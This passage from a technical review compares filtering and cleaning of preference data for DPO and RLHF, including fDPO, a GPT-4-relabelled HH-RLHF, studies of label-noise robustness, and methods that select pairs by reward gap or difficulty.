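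Two people also compared the models' answers to 50 prompts from each test set without knowing which model wrote each answer. They preferred fDPO in 66% of the helpfulness judgments and 60% of the harmlessness judgments. Both results are consistent with GPT-4o's judgments, but the harmlessness result is hard to distinguish from chance with so few prompts.

The filter added no computing time overall. A run took about 2.5 days with fDPO, including an hour to train the reward model, and 2.8 days with DPO. fDPO could make twice as many passes over the data, but each pass got shorter as the filter removed pairs.

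### What the gain proves

Removing pairs with weak chosen responses also changes the average quality gap between chosen and rejected responses. In the mix dataset, pairs from the low half have narrower gaps, so a filter that removes mostly those pairs leaves both better text and wider gaps. If DPO performs better after this filtering, the improvement could come from either change.

The filter also adds a separate reward model to DPO. That model gets no extra labels, but Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) found in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* that separate reward models generalise better than DPO's implicit reward. Some of fDPO's gain could therefore come from using a separate reward model, as RLHF already does. Morimura and colleagues describe the filter as a step towards RLHF.

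Another possibility is that fDPO benefits from taking fewer training steps, if eight passes were too many for the mix data. The learning curves suggest that this isn't the full explanation. When plotted against KL divergence, fDPO's reward approached that of DPO on the high dataset, so the filter seems to have done more than keep the policy closer to its starting point. Removing the same number of pairs at random would be a good test, but the team compared fDPO only with unfiltered DPO.

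The Anthropic-HH scores also cast doubt on the idea that weak chosen responses limit how good a DPO model's answers can be. On the helpfulness data with 25% original responses, the SFT model's answers averaged −1.27, and ordinary DPO raised its score on the test prompts by 1.42 points, to roughly 0.15. The chosen responses averaged only −0.54, and even the original ones averaged −0.29. The comparison is rough because the training and test prompts differ, but the DPO model seems to have scored higher than its chosen responses without any filtering.

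At that point, fDPO would start to discard most of the data. But delta learning shows that a pair can still be useful after the policy has surpassed its chosen response, as long as the rejected response is even worse. A filter that ignores the rejected response can't identify these pairs.

### The cleaned version of HH-RLHF

In *Elephant in the Room*, Liu, Yi and colleagues (2024) cleaned a version of HH-RLHF with 76,256 training pairs. They asked GPT-4 four times which response in each pair was better and removed the pairs on which its answers split two to two. They also removed toxic, identical and empty responses.

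| GPT-4's verdict on the training pair | Pairs | Share | Kept? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees with the original label | 51,714 | 67.8% | Yes |
| Disagrees with the original label | 20,938 | 27.5% | Yes |
| No clear winner | 2,368 | 3.1% | No |
| Toxic | 634 | 0.8% | No |
| Identical responses | 548 | 0.7% | No |
| An empty response | 54 | 0.1% | No |

They then trained Pythia 2.8B and LLaMA 7B with DPO, once on the original data and once on the cleaned data. Cleaning raised the average reward, measured with a separate reward model, Starling-34B, by 0.3 to 0.8 points on each of three test sets.

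Very little of the cleaning concerned text quality. Only 688 of the removed pairs, or 0.9% of the data, were toxic or had an empty response. The other removed pairs had two responses that were identical or too close to rank.

The 20,938 disagreements probably matter much more, but the paper is unclear about how the team used them. It describes these pairs as correctly labelled and the data as relabelled by GPT-4, which makes sense only if GPT-4's choice replaced the original label. The paper never states this, and its definition of a disagreement repeats the definition of an agreement, apparently by mistake. If the labels did change, 29% of the cleaned pairs were reversed, and better labels are the most likely source of the gain. Otherwise, the whole gain came from removing under 5% of the pairs, which would be surprising.

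The prompt to GPT-4 always listed the original chosen response first, so any bias toward the first answer would have hidden some disagreements with the original labels. Asking GPT-4 four times wouldn't correct that bias. The Starling reward models were also trained on GPT-4's rankings, so a policy trained on GPT-4's labels may score well with Starling-34B partly because both reflect GPT-4's preferences.

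Liu and colleagues ran PPO with four existing reward models, rather than with reward models trained separately on the original and cleaned data. Human judges preferred the policy's answer to the dataset's chosen response in 51% of cases with the least accurate reward model and in 80% with the most accurate. RLHF clearly does worse with a poor reward model, but we can't tell from these results whether cleaning the data would help RLHF less than it helps DPO.

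### Do reward models tolerate label errors better?

According to *A Comprehensive Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2024), a separate reward model learns general preferences and so smooths out noisy labels. If that were right, cleaning labels should help DPO more than RLHF.

In theory, random errors should affect both methods in the same way. Suppose one response truly wins with probability p, and a fraction ε of all labels is flipped at random. The observed win rate p′ then satisfies

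p′ − 1/2 = (1 − 2ε) · (p − 1/2)

With 30% of labels flipped, a response that should win 88% of the time appears to win 65%, and its apparent lead in reward shrinks from 2 points to about 0.63. But it still wins more often than it loses, as it would at any flip rate ε below one half. DPO and the reward model fit the same observed win rates, so with unlimited data both rank responses correctly. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proves that a reward with the correct ranking is enough for either method to improve on the reference model.

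Some experiments with reward models are consistent with this. In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024), accuracy hardly changed until 30–40% of labels were flipped, while the models' confidence fell towards 50%. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), a reward model scored 0.804 with 25% of its labels randomised and 0.757 with 50% randomised, on a standard benchmark where guessing would score about 0.5.

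Other reward models were less robust. Zhang, Jing and colleagues (2025), in *Two Minds Better Than One*, flipped 20% of the labels in several datasets. Reward model accuracy fell only from 68.1% to 66.5% with HH-RLHF, but from 83.9% to 69.4% with the carefully curated Skywork data. HH-RLHF already contains many errors, which may explain its smaller drop. When 20% of HH-RLHF's labels were flipped, DPO's win rate fell from 86.0% to 83.5% for helpfulness and from 71.0% to 69.5% for harmlessness. The team also reports that noisy labels substantially harm RLHF, but they tested this in a separate comparison, so the drops for DPO and RLHF can't be compared directly.

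Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024) come closest to a direct comparison in *Provably Robust DPO*. They trained GPT-2 large to write positive film reviews, using 10,000 pairs with 40% of the labels flipped. A sentiment classifier supplied both the correct labels and the final scores.

| Training labels | DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 40% flipped | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| 40% flipped, with a corrected loss | 0.99 | 0.94 |

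PPO lost about twice as much as DPO, the reverse of what the smoothing argument predicts. It is still weak evidence, since the task is simple and DPO's own score swung from 0.93 to 0.72 and back to 0.88 during training. The corrected loss in the last row assumes a known flip rate:

corrected loss = [ (1 − ε) · loss(pair as labelled) − ε · loss(pair reversed) ] / (1 − 2ε)

Averaged over random label flips, the corrected loss equals the loss on the correct labels, but it makes training noisier. In Chowdhury and colleagues' analysis, the corrected method needs about 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many pairs for the same guarantee, where ε is the fraction of labels flipped. That is 2.8 times as many pairs at 20% flips and 25 times as many at 40%.

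Several other studies test only one of the methods. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) finds DPO among the most fragile methods it tests, but it tests only DPO and its relatives. Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, trained a 770-million-parameter T5 model with DPO at noise levels from 5% to 50%. Below 30%, adding ten points of noise lowered the win rate by less than ten points. Above 40%, the same increase could lower it by 20 to 30 points. They expected PPO to behave similarly but didn't test it.

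Removing suspect pairs can help RLHF too, so better results from cleaned data are not a sign of a weakness specific to DPO. When Zhang, Jing and colleagues trained a reward model only on pairs that were consistently easy to fit, PPO produced a better policy than with a reward model trained on the full dataset, even though the subset was half the size. On harmlessness, the policy's win rate rose from 40.3% to 64.3%. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) similarly reports that PPO became more stable when reward model training suppressed wrong and ambiguous preferences.

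### Choosing pairs by gap or difficulty

Most recent methods for selecting DPO data don't select directly for good text. Gao and colleagues, for example, kept pairs with a large difference in gold reward, which selects for the gap in quality between the two responses. This improved DPO when labelling errors were concentrated in pairs with similar rewards, even though a typical threshold removed more than half the data. It didn't help when labels were flipped at random, because pairs with a large gap were then just as likely to be mislabelled. A very strict threshold made results worse because it left too little data.

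*Less is More* (2025) also selects pairs by reward gap. It trains Llama-3.2-3B on 2,000-pair subsets of three datasets and compares several selection rules with random selection and with training on the full dataset. Some rules use the gap in an outside reward model's scores, and others use the gap in DPO's implicit reward. *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) instead selects the hardest pairs, keeping the 10% with the smallest implicit reward gap under a model already trained with DPO.

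These two aims can conflict. *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?* (2025) points out that a pair with large gaps in both reward model score and implicit reward is valuable by the first rule but useless by the second, because the policy has already learned it. A reward model can also be wrong about the gap. In one of the paper's examples, it scored the incorrect answer much higher, while the policy's implicit reward was higher for the correct one.

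Choosing responses at random can be a strong baseline. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) uses active learning, in which an algorithm decides which responses are worth labelling. One of its baselines paired responses at random before labelling them. DPO on these random pairs improved the average of four benchmarks by 0.046, compared with 0.036 for UltraFeedback's original pairs on the same prompts. With two related training methods, IPO and SimPO, the original pairs did slightly better.

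*Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) compares active with random selection in online DPO and finds that random selection is hard to beat. Active selection may help less in online DPO because new responses keep coming in. fDPO works on a fixed dataset, where selection could matter more, but it has not yet been compared with random selection.
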